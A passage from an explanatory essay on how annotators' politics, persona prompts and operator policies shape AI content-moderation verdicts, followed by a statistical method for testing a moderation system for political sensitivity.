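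Two models with similar accuracy can still reach different verdicts on many texts. If each is right about 88% of the time, they might agree on every text, or disagree on as many as 24% if they never get the same text wrong. Feng and colleagues focus on accuracy, which doesn't show how often their versions disagreed.

Still, the experiment shows that politics can enter a moderation system without any change of annotators. The hate speech detectors learned from the same set of nearly 77,000 labels, but this training did not fully erase the influence of the earlier text. A platform that carefully balances its annotators could therefore still end up with a politically skewed model.

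Feng and colleagues suggest combining models with different political leanings. Their combination scored 90.2% on hate speech and 90.9% on misinformation, compared with 88.8% and 88.6% for the best single model. But combining several models usually helps whatever their politics. To show that political variety contributed to the gain, the researchers would need to show that their combination outperforms one whose models all lean the same way.

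### Changing the annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to test the influence of annotators without the expense of hiring a second pool to relabel everything and then retraining the model. The system predicts how each existing annotator would label a new text, and the operator chooses whose predictions count.

The labels came from a survey that Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) describe in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. In the survey, 17,280 Americans rated the toxicity of social media comments from 0 to 4, and five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. Participants also reported their politics, race, gender, age and other characteristics.

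Jury learning predicts a person's ratings much as a film recommendation service does. It represents the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to as lists of numbers. A language model produces the numbers for the comment, so the system can handle comments that nobody has rated. The annotator's numbers capture how that person differs from others in the same groups. A neural network combines these lists to predict how the annotator would rate the comment.

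The operator then specifies the makeup of a jury, usually of 12 people, such as six liberals and six conservatives. The system draws matching annotators at random and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median of the averages. In their tests, Gordon and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if the median was at least 1, the rating for "slightly toxic".

The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose liberal jurors would rate a comment 1.2 on average and conservative jurors 0.7. A jury of six liberals and six conservatives would average 0.95, so the comment would stay up. Replacing one conservative with a liberal would raise the average to 0.99, and replacing two would raise it to 1.03, which is enough to flag the comment. This shows a moderator that the verdict depends on the make-up of the jury, which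 a conventional classifier would not show.

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions against real ratings of comments that the system had not seen. A conventional classifier, which gives the same answer for everyone, missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding only the annotators' group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Group traits such as politics, race, gender and age therefore provided less than a third of the total improvement, and most of it came from each person's own record of ratings.

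The researchers asked 18 moderators of Discord, Reddit and Twitch communities to each design a jury, and analysed 16 of the juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. Replacing the conventional classifier with these juries changed an average of 13.6% of verdicts, a measure called the flip rate. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37% for the rest.

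Most of that 13.6% came from characteristics other than politics, because the moderators' juries had about the same shares of liberals and conservatives as the dataset. Some of it probably came from the method too, because the comparison was with a different type of model, which would sometimes have disagreed even with a jury that matched the dataset exactly. A cleaner test of the effect of politics would run two juries that differ only in politics through the same system. The data for it already exist, since the dataset includes more than 3,600 conservatives and 5,300 liberals.

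With jury learning, the verdict still depends on annotators' views, but the operator must choose which annotators to include and can change that choice without retraining the model.

### Changing the prompt

In persona prompting, an operator tells a language model to answer as a described person. This takes one sentence and no training, so it is the easiest of these interventions to carry out, deliberately or by accident.

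Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, used 200,000 personas, which are computer-written descriptions of people. They had six models answer the Political Compass Test as each persona. For each model, they then selected 400 personas with extreme scores, 100 from each corner of the compass, and had the model judge the same posts or memes while playing each persona.

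Personas hardly changed the accuracy of the three models that read text. For instance, Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the smaller models that judged memes, whose accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. Civelli and colleagues also counted how often each model called a post hateful, whether or not the label was correct.

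| Model | Right-authoritarian | Left-authoritarian | Right-libertarian | Left-libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.5% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.1% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |

All three models flagged the most posts with left-libertarian personas. The rest of the order varied, and Qwen2.5-32B flagged the fewest with left-authoritarian personas, so the left-right divide alone doesn't explain the differences. The flag rate could rise by five points without affecting accuracy because the extra flags caught more real hate speech but also hit more harmless posts, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

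Civelli and colleagues also measured how well personas agreed with one another. For Llama-3.1-70B, average kappa was 0.88 between personas from the same corner and 0.84 between personas from different corners. By a rough calculation, personas from the same corner disagreed on about 5.5% of posts, and personas from different corners disagreed on about 7%. Switching to another persona with similar politics therefore changed almost as many verdicts as switching to one with different politics.

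Politics mattered much more for attacks on political groups. The researchers tested this with 688 Reddit posts that annotators had labelled as abusive towards groups such as liberals or Republicans. For the same model, agreement (kappa) was 0.58 within a corner and 0.41 between corners, which means very roughly that 20% and 29% of verdicts differed.

They summarised the differences with odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With left-wing personas, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 69.6% of the attacks on liberals, so the odds were 0.696/0.304 = 2.29. With right-wing personas it flagged 51.0%, so the odds were 0.510/0.490 = 1.04. The odds ratio is 2.29/1.04, or about 2.2. A ratio above 1 means the model flagged more with left-wing personas, and a ratio below 1 means it flagged more with right-wing ones. The left-wing personas produced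 only about 1.4 times as many flags here, not 2.2 times, because the ratio compares odds rather than probabilities.

| Group attacked | Llama-3.1-70B, left-wing personas | Llama-3.1-70B, right-wing personas | Odds ratio, Llama-3.1-70B | Odds ratio, Qwen2.5-32B | Odds ratio, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
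| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

The smallest model flagged more content when given a left-wing persona, regardless of the target. The two larger models flagged more attacks on the persona's own side. Civelli and colleagues worry that this defensiveness will grow as models become more capable. It may, but three models from two families are weak evidence for a trend.

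Because annotators had labelled all 688 posts as abusive, flagging one always counted as correct. A model that protects its persona's side might also flag ordinary criticism of that side, which would be a worse fault in a moderation system. Testing for this would require a matching set of harmless political posts.

### Political profiles and moral instructions

Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, gave models more explicit political roles. Eight models took the roles of a far-right conservative, a moderate conservative, a centrist and a left-wing progressive to judge about 300 tweets on the 2020 American election, with versions in English, Polish and Russian.

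Models that reasoned at length before answering separated the profiles sharply. With DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, the far-right profile's verdicts correlated strongly with one another across languages (0.79 to 0.93), but their correlations with the progressive profile's verdicts ranged from −0.37 to 0.01. DeepSeek-V3, a large model that answered without this reasoning, hardly distinguished the profiles, and its far-right verdicts matched its progressive verdicts about as well as they matched its far-right verdicts in another language.

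The profiles, though, partly specified what the models should find offensive. Linda Carter, the moderate conservative, is described as someone who "dislikes extreme rhetoric from both sides" and might find vulgar or conspiratorial tweets offensive even from the right. A model that follows this description is applying a short written policy as much as imagining a conservative. Pihulski and Kocoń also discarded cases in which a reasoning model's five attempts split three to two, which probably makes the profiles look more distinct than they were.

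In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) assigned models moral values instead of a political identity. They gave 12 models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected one moral foundation, and told the models that these answers matched their own moral outlook. The models then took the Political Compass Test. The table gives the average difference in test scores between endorsing and rejecting each foundation. Negative numbers are shifts to the economic left or towards social libertarianism.

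| Foundation endorsed | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 |
| Loyalty | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Authority | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| Sanctity | 0.6 | 4.8 |

The directions of these moves match those in surveys of people, but the sizes probably don't. The moves are large on a 20-point scale, whereas in the surveys care is only weakly related to politics. The moves are large partly because Yuan and colleagues compared complete endorsement with complete rejection, and very few people reject care altogether. The models may also have learned a tidier link between morality and politics than exists in real life, perhaps from psychology papers that describe it.

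The shifts were mostly larger when the model had to play a political strategist trying to win over a voter with those values. In that role, endorsing authority moved the social score by 9.3 points instead of 6.8. The models only answered political questions, so these results do not show that moral instructions change moderation verdicts.

### Whether personas resemble real annotators

A persona experiment shows how a model responds when told to act like a conservative. If real conservatives respond the same way, a platform could simulate a balanced panel instead of recruiting one.

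Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) made the comparison directly in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, one of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed, in which 8,472 people gave about 136,000 labels. For each label, they told a model called Solar the annotator's gender, race, religion, ideology, age and other traits, and asked it to label the same post. This produced a copy of the dataset with a simulated annotator in place of each real one.

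They then tested 1,950 combinations of an annotator's trait and a target's trait, such as Christians judging attacks on bisexual people. Real annotators with and without the trait differed significantly in 46% of the combinations, but simulated annotators differed significantly in only 3.3%.

The simulated differences also went in the wrong directions. For each combination, Giorgi and colleagues took the pairs of labels that disagreed and calculated the share in which the group with the trait was harsher minus the share in which it was milder. This gives a score from −1 (always milder) to 1 (always harsher). In the 36 combinations where real and simulated annotators both showed a significant difference, the correlation between their scores was −0.105. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and 0.2, but even 0.2 would be a poor match. Three other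 models did no better.

Some of the simulated differences look like stereotypes. Solar flagged much less hate against bisexual people when given a Christian persona, but real religious annotators in the same dataset tended to flag more hate than other people. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, the odds of rating a comment toxic were also 1.84 times as high for people who called religion very important as for those who called it unimportant. Neither result is specific to attacks on bisexual people, so the persona's labels could still be accurate for those. But a model trained on a lot of text about Christians disapproving of bisexuality might well exaggerate how much this disapproval affects their labels, much as people exaggerate the moral views of their political opponents.

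The gap between 46% and 3.3% may be misleading. The significance tests did not account for each person supplying about 17 labels, so a few unusual annotators could have produced some of the human differences. The models were also small, with at most about 11 billion parameters. Pihulski and Kocoń found that reasoning models respond more strongly to political profiles, so such models might show bigger differences. Bigger differences would not necessarily be more accurate, however, and Pihulski and Kocoń did not compare their results with the tweets' real annotators.

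Jury learning suggests that personas leave out information about individuals that even a better model couldn't recover. A persona gives a model roughly the information that Gordon and colleagues gave their groups-only version, which predicted individuals only a little better than a conventional classifier did. Civelli and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hu and Collier, in which personas often explained less than 10% of the variation in people's labels on subjective tasks.

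The defensive personas may therefore be caricatures. Appel and colleagues found that real Republicans were equally willing to remove false headlines whichever party the headlines helped. Their finding concerns false news, not abuse, but it is a reason to check before assuming that right-wing annotators would protect their own side as Llama-3.1-70B did.

The persona experiments are still useful for a different, practical question, which is what happens when an operator or user puts a political description into a moderation system's prompt.

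### A threshold for each user

Some systems follow different views by design rather than as a side effect. One simple way to do this is to keep the model unchanged and let each person's preferences determine how strict it is. Kumar and colleagues tried this with toxicity scores from Perspective API, setting a threshold for each participant based on which comments that person did not want to see.

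The best single threshold for everyone was right only 37% of the time. Personal thresholds raised average accuracy to 68%, which the researchers describe as an 86% improvement. 71.5% of participants did better with a personal threshold.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers chose thresholds using a measure that gives more weight to catching unwanted comments than to avoiding false alarms, so the single threshold flagged most of the comments. By a rough calculation from their figures, a filter that never flagged anything would have been right about 60% of the time. They also appear to have chosen and scored each threshold on the same 20 or so comments, which makes any personal threshold look better than it is. Still, the result shows that people differ a great deal. The best threshold for 21.6% of participants was zero, which means flagging everything.

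Setting thresholds by political group instead of by person did not improve accuracy, but setting them by age group improved it by 21%. Conservatives were about as likely as liberals to rate a random comment as toxic.

Politics may still matter. Sap and colleagues found that conservatives were stricter about swearing and liberals were stricter about racism. A threshold can't capture this difference, because lowering it flags more of both. A system that responds to political differences therefore needs to let users control which kinds of content it flags, as well as how much to allow.

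### A policy supplied by the operator

Models that judge posts against a written policy let operators control which standards the model applies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this approach "bring-your-own-policy", meaning that the operator's definitions, categories and thresholds guide the decision. Two communities can therefore run the same model under different rules.

This would let different forums treat the chatbot reply about smoking marijuana for anxiety differently. A forum for medical cannabis patients could permit any mention of personal use, while a forum for schoolchildren could prohibit every mention. Each would get consistent verdicts without having to find annotators who share its outlook.

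This is inexpensive to try. OpenAI released the models in two sizes under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and the trade news site TechInformed reports that the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The models write out their reasoning, which OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes as fully available to the operator, so a moderator can check whether a verdict rests on the policy or on something else.

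According to TechInformed, the models did better than gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's own test of accuracy across several policies. That is encouraging, but average accuracy can hide political differences, as it did for Feng and colleagues and for Civelli and colleagues. An operator would want to know whether a model applies a conservative forum's policy as faithfully as a progressive one's. A model trained on politically lopsided text might interpret a vague word such as "demeaning" with a political slant under both policies.

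### Whether moderation should adapt

Gordon and colleagues begin their case for adapting with the fact that no classifier can satisfy everyone. Every system already has a jury, which in a conventional system is whoever happened to label the data. In the toxicity dataset, that hidden jury was 74% White. Choosing the jury openly doesn't introduce a value judgement, because relying on whoever labelled the data already involves one.

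They also argue that some people are better placed to judge certain comments. LGBTQ+ annotators may recognise a transphobic remark that others miss, so a platform could reserve jury seats for them when a comment concerns LGBTQ+ issues. Most of the moderators who designed juries gave more seats to the groups that the sample comments attacked.

One objection to letting a community choose whose views a model follows is that the community may want its prejudices respected. Gordon and colleagues concede that if an operator selects racist jurors, "then the resulting model will be racist". Written policies carry the same risk, because a forum whose members enjoy mocking immigrants could write rules that allow it, and a model that follows instructions well would enforce those rules. An operator might also introduce prejudice unintentionally, by balancing a jury by party and so seating more people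 who see nothing wrong with posts about disliking Black doctors.

They reply that platforms should publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. They compare this to the right of parties in an American court to object when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds. Such openness would help on a large platform watched by critics and journalists, but it would do little on a forum whose members are proud of their standards.

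Personal filters avoid part of this problem, because someone who tolerates racist jokes doesn't impose that choice on anyone else's feed. But they don't protect the targets of abuse. If a post publishes a woman's address and urges readers to visit her, hiding it from her makes her less safe. Many people who object to a post also think hiding it isn't enough. When participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues wanted a comment out of their own sight, about 70% of the time they also thought it should not be allowed online at all.

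A common answer is to set a minimum standard for everyone and adapt only above it. Kumar and colleagues similarly present personal thresholds as a way to handle "gray areas" that don't break a platform's rules. This seems right for swearing, where the person who chooses the setting is also the one affected by it. It works less well when a post harms someone other than the reader.

The minimum also has to be the same for everyone, so people will still disagree along political lines about what it should include. Agreeing on threats is probably easy, but agreeing on dehumanising language is not, since it divided Democrats and Republicans most in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues. A platform can't resolve that disagreement by offering each side its own setting, because both settings would affect the people whom the posts describe as vermin.

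Adapting can also let a platform avoid responsibility. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could blame the jury for an unpopular removal and never take a position of its own. They insist that whoever deploys the classifier remains accountable for its decisions. The principle is sound but needs enforcement, and a company that lets thousands of communities write their own policies can plausibly claim that it hasn't read them all.

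## How to test a system for political sensitivity

A team that owns a moderation system can retrain it on different people's labels and count the verdicts that change, which outside auditors can rarely do. A complete test has other parts too, because retraining doesn't show which kinds of text divide annotators or whether users of different parties would accept the verdicts. Suppose the team has built its system on rules of thumb. The system finds the rules that apply to a text, predicts how serious it is to break each one, and then flags the text or lets it through.

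### Deciding what counts as failure

Anthropic, which publishes political tests of its own models, says that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). A team therefore has to choose a definition and should write it down before collecting data. If it chooses afterwards, it can nearly always find a measure on which its system looks fair.

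To test for dependence, the team changes the annotators but keeps the policy and settings the same. The verdicts should not change. To test for responsiveness, the team keeps the same annotators and changes the policy, or the viewpoint the system is set to follow. The verdicts should move towards those of real people who hold the new viewpoint, and change only on texts the old and new viewpoints treat differently. A system that allowed every text would pass the dependence test but fail the responsiveness test.

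For dependence, the team might decide that the system fails if switching from liberal to conservative annotators changes at least 2 percentage points more verdicts than switching between two random groups. The 2-point threshold is a judgement about how much political influence is tolerable. The system fails if the result's whole margin of error lies above 2 points and passes if it all lies below. Otherwise, the team needs more data. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't count as a pass, because a small enough study will rarely detect a difference even if there is one.

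### Choosing the texts

Contested texts are fairly rare in ordinary traffic. When Weerasooriya and colleagues ran their nine classifiers on news comments, only 10.1% of the comments split the classifiers five to four. For their annotation study, they deliberately sampled such comments alongside ones that nearly all or nearly none of the classifiers flagged. Classifier disagreement is an easy way to find hard texts, but a text can confuse classifiers without dividing liberals from conservatives. A small pilot with liberal and conservative annotators measures that division more directly. The team should then collect fresh labels for the texts it picks, because some of them will have looked divisive only by chance.

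The sample also needs uncontested controls, such as explicit threats and harmless recipes. If liberals and conservatives seem to disagree about a recipe, the likely cause is careless work or a mistake in the data.

Both contested texts and controls should cover several types of content, such as swearing, racial prejudice, insults to religion and attacks on political parties, because the political side that judges more strictly can change from one type to another. Tests of a system based on rules of thumb should also include texts to which several rules apply, such as the chatbot's reply about marijuana.

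The sample contains a larger share of contested texts than real traffic does, so the team has to reweight its results. Suppose annotators' politics changes 12% of verdicts on contested texts and 1% on the rest. If half the sample is contested, politics changes 6.5% of verdicts overall. On a platform where a tenth of posts are contested, it changes 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.1%.

### Recruiting the annotators

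Each text needs equal numbers of liberal and conservative annotators, for example six of each. Using quotas to balance the whole panel isn't enough because, as Maurer and colleagues point out, a pool of annotators can mirror the population even when the few people who label a given batch of texts do not.

The team should ask annotators where they stand on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, and ask separately which party they support. In the election posts that Wang and colleagues studied, use of the label "speculation" was more strongly associated with ideology than with party (0.27 versus 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1).

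The team should measure annotators' moral values separately from their politics, which helps to explain any political gap in the labels. It can use a questionnaire such as the MFQ-2, after checking that the questions work the same way in both political groups. Annotators should fill it in after labelling, so that a question about purity, for example, doesn't affect how they read the posts. If liberals and conservatives with similar moral scores label posts alike, recruiting people with a range of moral scores may work better than recruiting by party.

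### Measuring the gap in labels

A mixed-effects model estimates the political gap separately from differences between individual annotators and texts. For two content types, it is

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + β₁Cᵢ + β₂Tⱼ + β₃(Cᵢ × Tⱼ) + uᵢ + vⱼ.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that annotator i flags text j.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pᵢⱼ | The probability that annotator i flags text j |
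| Cᵢ | The annotator's ideology: −½ for a liberal, ½ for a conservative |
| Tⱼ | The content type: −½ for racial prejudice, ½ for swearing |
| β₀ | The general tendency to flag |
| β₁ | The gap between conservatives and liberals, averaged over the two content types |
| β₂ | The gap between swearing and prejudice, averaged over the two political groups |
| β₃ | The interaction: how much the political gap differs between swearing and prejudice |
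| uᵢ | The random effect for the annotator: how strict this person is compared with others of the same politics |
| vⱼ | The random effect for the text: how objectionable it is compared with others of its type |

The political gap for a content type is β₁ + β₃Tⱼ. Suppose that β₃ is 1.6 and every other term is zero. The gap is then 0.8 for swearing and −0.8 for prejudice, which gives these flagging rates:

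| Content type | Liberals flag | Conservatives flag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Racial prejudice | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An analysis without the interaction would find no political difference, although the groups differ by 20 points on each type of text. The average also depends on the mix of texts. If three quarters of them contained swearing, conservatives would look 10 points stricter overall.

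With more than two content types, the model needs extra β terms for each additional type. A fuller version also includes random slopes, which let the effect of content type vary between annotators and the effect of ideology vary between texts. Without them, a team can mistake the effect of a few unusual posts for evidence about racial prejudice in general. Maurer and colleagues saw reasons to include random slopes but could not fit them in an analysis with thousands of possible effects. A team that plans a handful of terms in advance is more likely to be able to fit them.

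Severity ratings from 1 to 5 need an ordinal version of the model, which treats the ratings as ordered steps. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used one to analyse how 1,095 Americans and Germans rated chatbot replies to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the replies as more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did, but the two groups' toxicity ratings did not differ significantly. The model did not include an interaction between politics and content, so opposite political differences on different kinds of reply could have cancelled out in the toxicity result.

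To study the role of moral values, the team can refit the model with each annotator's moral scores added. If the political terms shrink, moral values may explain part of the gap, though a third factor, such as religious upbringing, could cause both.

### Retraining on each group's labels

*Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) offers a template for testing whether differences between groups' labels persist in the trained system. The researchers used Wikipedia comments that annotators had checked for personal attacks. For each trait, such as age, they kept comments with labels from at least six people in each of two groups. They made three versions of the data, with labels from six members of one group, six members of the other, or three of each. They trained 20 classifiers on each version, drawing new annotators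 every time.

Al Kuwatly and colleagues found that their classifiers' performance differed significantly with the annotators' age, education and first language, but not with their gender. They did not test politics, but a team could use the same design to test for political differences.

The design doesn't measure how often two models disagree when their annotators don't differ politically, and such disagreement can be common. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same labels, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the original. On average, two of these disagreed on 8.3% of texts, and the 35 did not all agree on 34% of texts. The versions disagreed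 more on texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some that the annotators had judged unanimously.

An 8% disagreement between a liberal-trained and a conservative-trained model might therefore be due to chance. To get a baseline, a team should divide the same annotators into two random groups, matching the political groups in size, and train a model on each. All of a person's labels have to go into the same group. Otherwise both models learn that person's habits, and the baseline comes out too low.

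Here is an invented result for 2,000 test texts:

| Comparison | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal-trained and conservative-trained models disagree | 280 | 14% |
| – only the liberal-trained model flags the text | 200 | 10% |
| – only the conservative-trained model flags the text | 80 | 4% |
| Models trained on random halves disagree | 180 | 9% |

The flip rate between the political groups is 14%, which is 5 percentage points above the 9% that two groups of this size produce anyway. The liberal-trained model also flags 120 more texts than the other model, a net difference of 6 percentage points.

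The team should report both the net difference and the excess. If each model had flagged 140 texts that the other allowed, the net difference would be zero, but the excess would still be 5 points. To tell whether the groups differ in general strictness or over particular texts, the team can adjust one model's threshold until both models flag the same number of texts, then do the same for the random halves. If the excess disappears, the groups differed mostly in strictness.

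The excess can be much smaller than the share of texts whose verdict depends on politics, because small differences in how often the two groups' models flag a text barely raise it. Suppose that, over many rounds of training, liberal-trained models flag a certain text 60% of the time and conservative-trained models flag it 40% of the time. Two models from opposite groups will disagree about it 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Two models from mixed halves, which each flag it half the time, will disagree 50% of the time. The excess is only 2 points, although the text's chance of being flagged differs by 20 points between the political groups.

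With 2,000 texts, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 7 points for the excess and from about 4.4 to 7.6 for the net difference. These intervals cover how much the results might change with other texts, but not how much they might change if the four models were trained with different annotators or seeds. Even the random halves can have a sizeable net difference, because one half might contain several strict annotators.

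The team therefore needs many random splits. Suppose that 200 of them give disagreement rates from 6% to 12%, with an average of 9%. The political split's 14% is outside that range, so chance is a poor explanation. If the average were still 9% but 20 of the 200 splits reached 14% or more, a tenth of the random splits would show at least as much disagreement as the political one, and the team couldn't confidently attribute the disagreement to politics. Neither the average nor a single random split would distinguish the two cases.

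This is a permutation test, which *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) applies directly to annotators' labels by shuffling the annotators' demographic profiles and recalculating the result each time. The team needs at least 19 random splits for a significant result at the usual 5% level, because the political split can then be the most extreme of 20. The team should also repeat the political training with new seeds, use the same number of seeds for every random split, and compare the averages. If it tests many content types, it should correct for the number of tests.

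Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The result held across seven models, but all seven learned from the same two groups of people, so if the liberals in the study happened to be unusual, every model would have reflected that. The main results don't include a comparison between random halves of the data, which would show how large a difference chance could produce.

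Even a clear excess doesn't prove that politics is the cause, because conservative annotators may also be older or more religious than liberal ones. This matters little to a platform that only wants to know what would happen if it changed its annotators, but a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of politics should match the groups on such traits.

### Swapping the target

A system can flag attacks on one party more often than equivalent attacks on the other, regardless of who its annotators were. To test for this, testers write pairs of texts that differ only in the target, such as "Democrats are parasites" and "Republicans are parasites", and count the pairs in which the system flags one version and allows the other. For example, if it flagged only the attack on Democrats in 36 of 400 pairs and only the attack on Republicans in 12, its flag rate would be 6 percentage points higher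 for attacks on Democrats. The pairs should include ordinary criticism as well as abuse, so that the test can also show whether the system flags criticism needlessly.

This test needs a baseline too. Swapping the names of two similar towns shows how often the verdict changes just because a word has changed. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), which tests language models on parties and leaders in India and the United States, asks them which of two nearly identical sentences is more plausible. It varies the order of the parties, runs each prompt three times and records refusals. A moderation system that judges one text at a time has no order to vary, but the team should still repeat each request and count refusals, since a system might refuse to judge attacks on one party more often.

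Some swaps are unfair because they change more than the target. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls these asymmetric counterfactuals and gives the example of "black power" and "white power". The first is a slogan of a movement against racism and the second a slogan of white supremacists, so a system should treat them differently. Political swaps have similar problems:

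- Swapping the parties in "Republicans won the 2024 presidential election" turns a true statement into a false one.
- Some insults exist for only one side and have no close equivalent for the other.
- A policy may protect one target and not the other. If it covers religion but not party, replacing "Muslims" with "Republicans" should change the verdict.

A politically mixed panel should judge whether each pair is fair before anyone sees the system's verdicts. Removing the disputed pairs makes the results easier to interpret but also removes some of the arguments users care about most. Anthropic's paired prompts, which make opposing requests on the same topic, cover more of these arguments, although the two prompts may differ in tone or difficulty as well as politics.

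The team can also run the swaps through its liberal-trained and conservative-trained models. If one is harsher on attacks against Democrats and the other on attacks against Republicans, the annotators are a likely source of the bias. If both favour the same party, a more likely source is something they share, such as the text the underlying model learned from.

### Comparing errors across groups of users

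The test so far shows whether verdicts change, but not which political group's views they match. To find that out, the team needs a second panel to judge the test texts, made up of platform users who supplied none of the training labels. For each content type, the team then counts two kinds of error against each group's majority view: texts the system flags but the group would allow, and texts the system allows but the group would flag. Comparing how many posts the system removes from each party can't replace this, because the parties may break the rules at different rates.

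In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) made this kind of comparison for gender. They trained ten classifiers on men's labels of Wikipedia comments, ten on women's and ten on a mixture, and tested them against new labels from each group. The table shows the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught.

| Classifiers trained on | By men's standard | By women's standard |
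|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 46% | 42% |
| Women's labels | 47% | 43% |

Changing whose labels the classifiers were trained on made a difference of 1 point, while changing whose labels they were tested against made a difference of 4. Replacing male annotators with female ones in the training data would therefore have helped women very little. A political test could give the same result, and a team that only retrained its system would miss the larger effect.

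A system may also match one group less well because that group's members disagree with one another. Prabhakaran and colleagues divide the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else. A result of 1 means that membership makes no difference. In the news comments that Pandita and colleagues reanalysed, the ratio is about 1.2 for Democrats and 0.9 for Republicans. A system might therefore agree slightly less often with Republicans only because they are a less uniform group. A fair test is whether the system matches the group's members as well as a typical member matches the others.

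### How many people and texts

More labels from the same people are a poor substitute for more people. With n annotators in each political group and m texts per annotator, the standard error of the gap in flagging rates is roughly

√(2(τ² + s²/m)/n),

where τ is how much people of the same politics vary in strictness and s² is the noise in a single label. Suppose τ is 15 percentage points (0.15) and s² is 0.2. The last column shows the smallest true gap that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

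| Annotators per group | Texts per annotator | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 400 | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 40 | 3.3 points |

Ten times as many labels from the same 200 people barely help, while four times as many people halve the detectable gap.

The retraining test is less precise for a single content type than for the full set of texts. If the 2,000 test texts cover five content types equally, each type has 400, and the margin of error on its excess is about 4.5 points either way, compared with about 2 for the full set. A team that wants the same precision for each type would need 2,000 texts per type.

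Often only a small fraction of an existing dataset meets these requirements. Of the 115,864 comments that Al Kuwatly and colleagues started with, only 5,501 had labels from six men and six women, and only 2,547 had labels from six native and six non-native speakers of English. Collecting new labels is often the only option. At the 10 cents per comment that Weerasooriya and colleagues paid, twelve labels for each of 5,000 training texts would cost $6,000, and fairer pay would raise that.

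### Wording and answer scales

The size of a political gap can depend on the question asked, so the team should give the panel the same question and guidelines that its real annotators get. It can also give a random half of the panel a second wording. If the gap appears with only one wording, the team should report this.

The wording of the texts also matters, so the team should include paraphrases. A language model can write them, as one did for Rystrøm's audit of Delphi, but someone should check that each paraphrase keeps the moral point. Paraphrases of the same post are not independent, so the mixed-effects model needs a random effect for the original post.

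The answer scale and the method of combining ratings can also change the trained model. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, training on every five-point rating reduced a model's toxicity score by 0.242. Training on yes-or-no versions of the same ratings reduced it by 0.198, and training on the majority vote instead of every rating reduced it by 0.158. The political models and the random halves must therefore use the same scale and the same method of combining ratings, preferably those of the live system.

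### Testing the rules as well as the labels

Annotators who write rules of thumb may differ most in which rule they think of, and a test of labels alone would miss this. The team can ask the same panel to write rules for the same texts, then train one rule-writing model on each political group's rules and others on random halves, as before.

Two rules can use different words for the same judgement, so the team can't count flips directly. Raters who don't know where the rules came from can judge whether two models' rules for a text make the same moral point. If politics affects the choice of rule, the political groups' models should produce more mismatches than the random halves. The team can also pass each model's rules to the same verdict step and count the verdicts that change. A separate, balanced panel should rate the severity of all the rules, so that any difference in verdicts must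 come from the choice of rules, not from how harshly their writers rated them.

The Moral Integrity Corpus would allow a first test of political sensitivity, but only about 46 of its workers leaned conservative, so a few prolific writers could dominate the result. Splitting the data randomly by worker would show how much individual writers affect it.

### When the training data are closed

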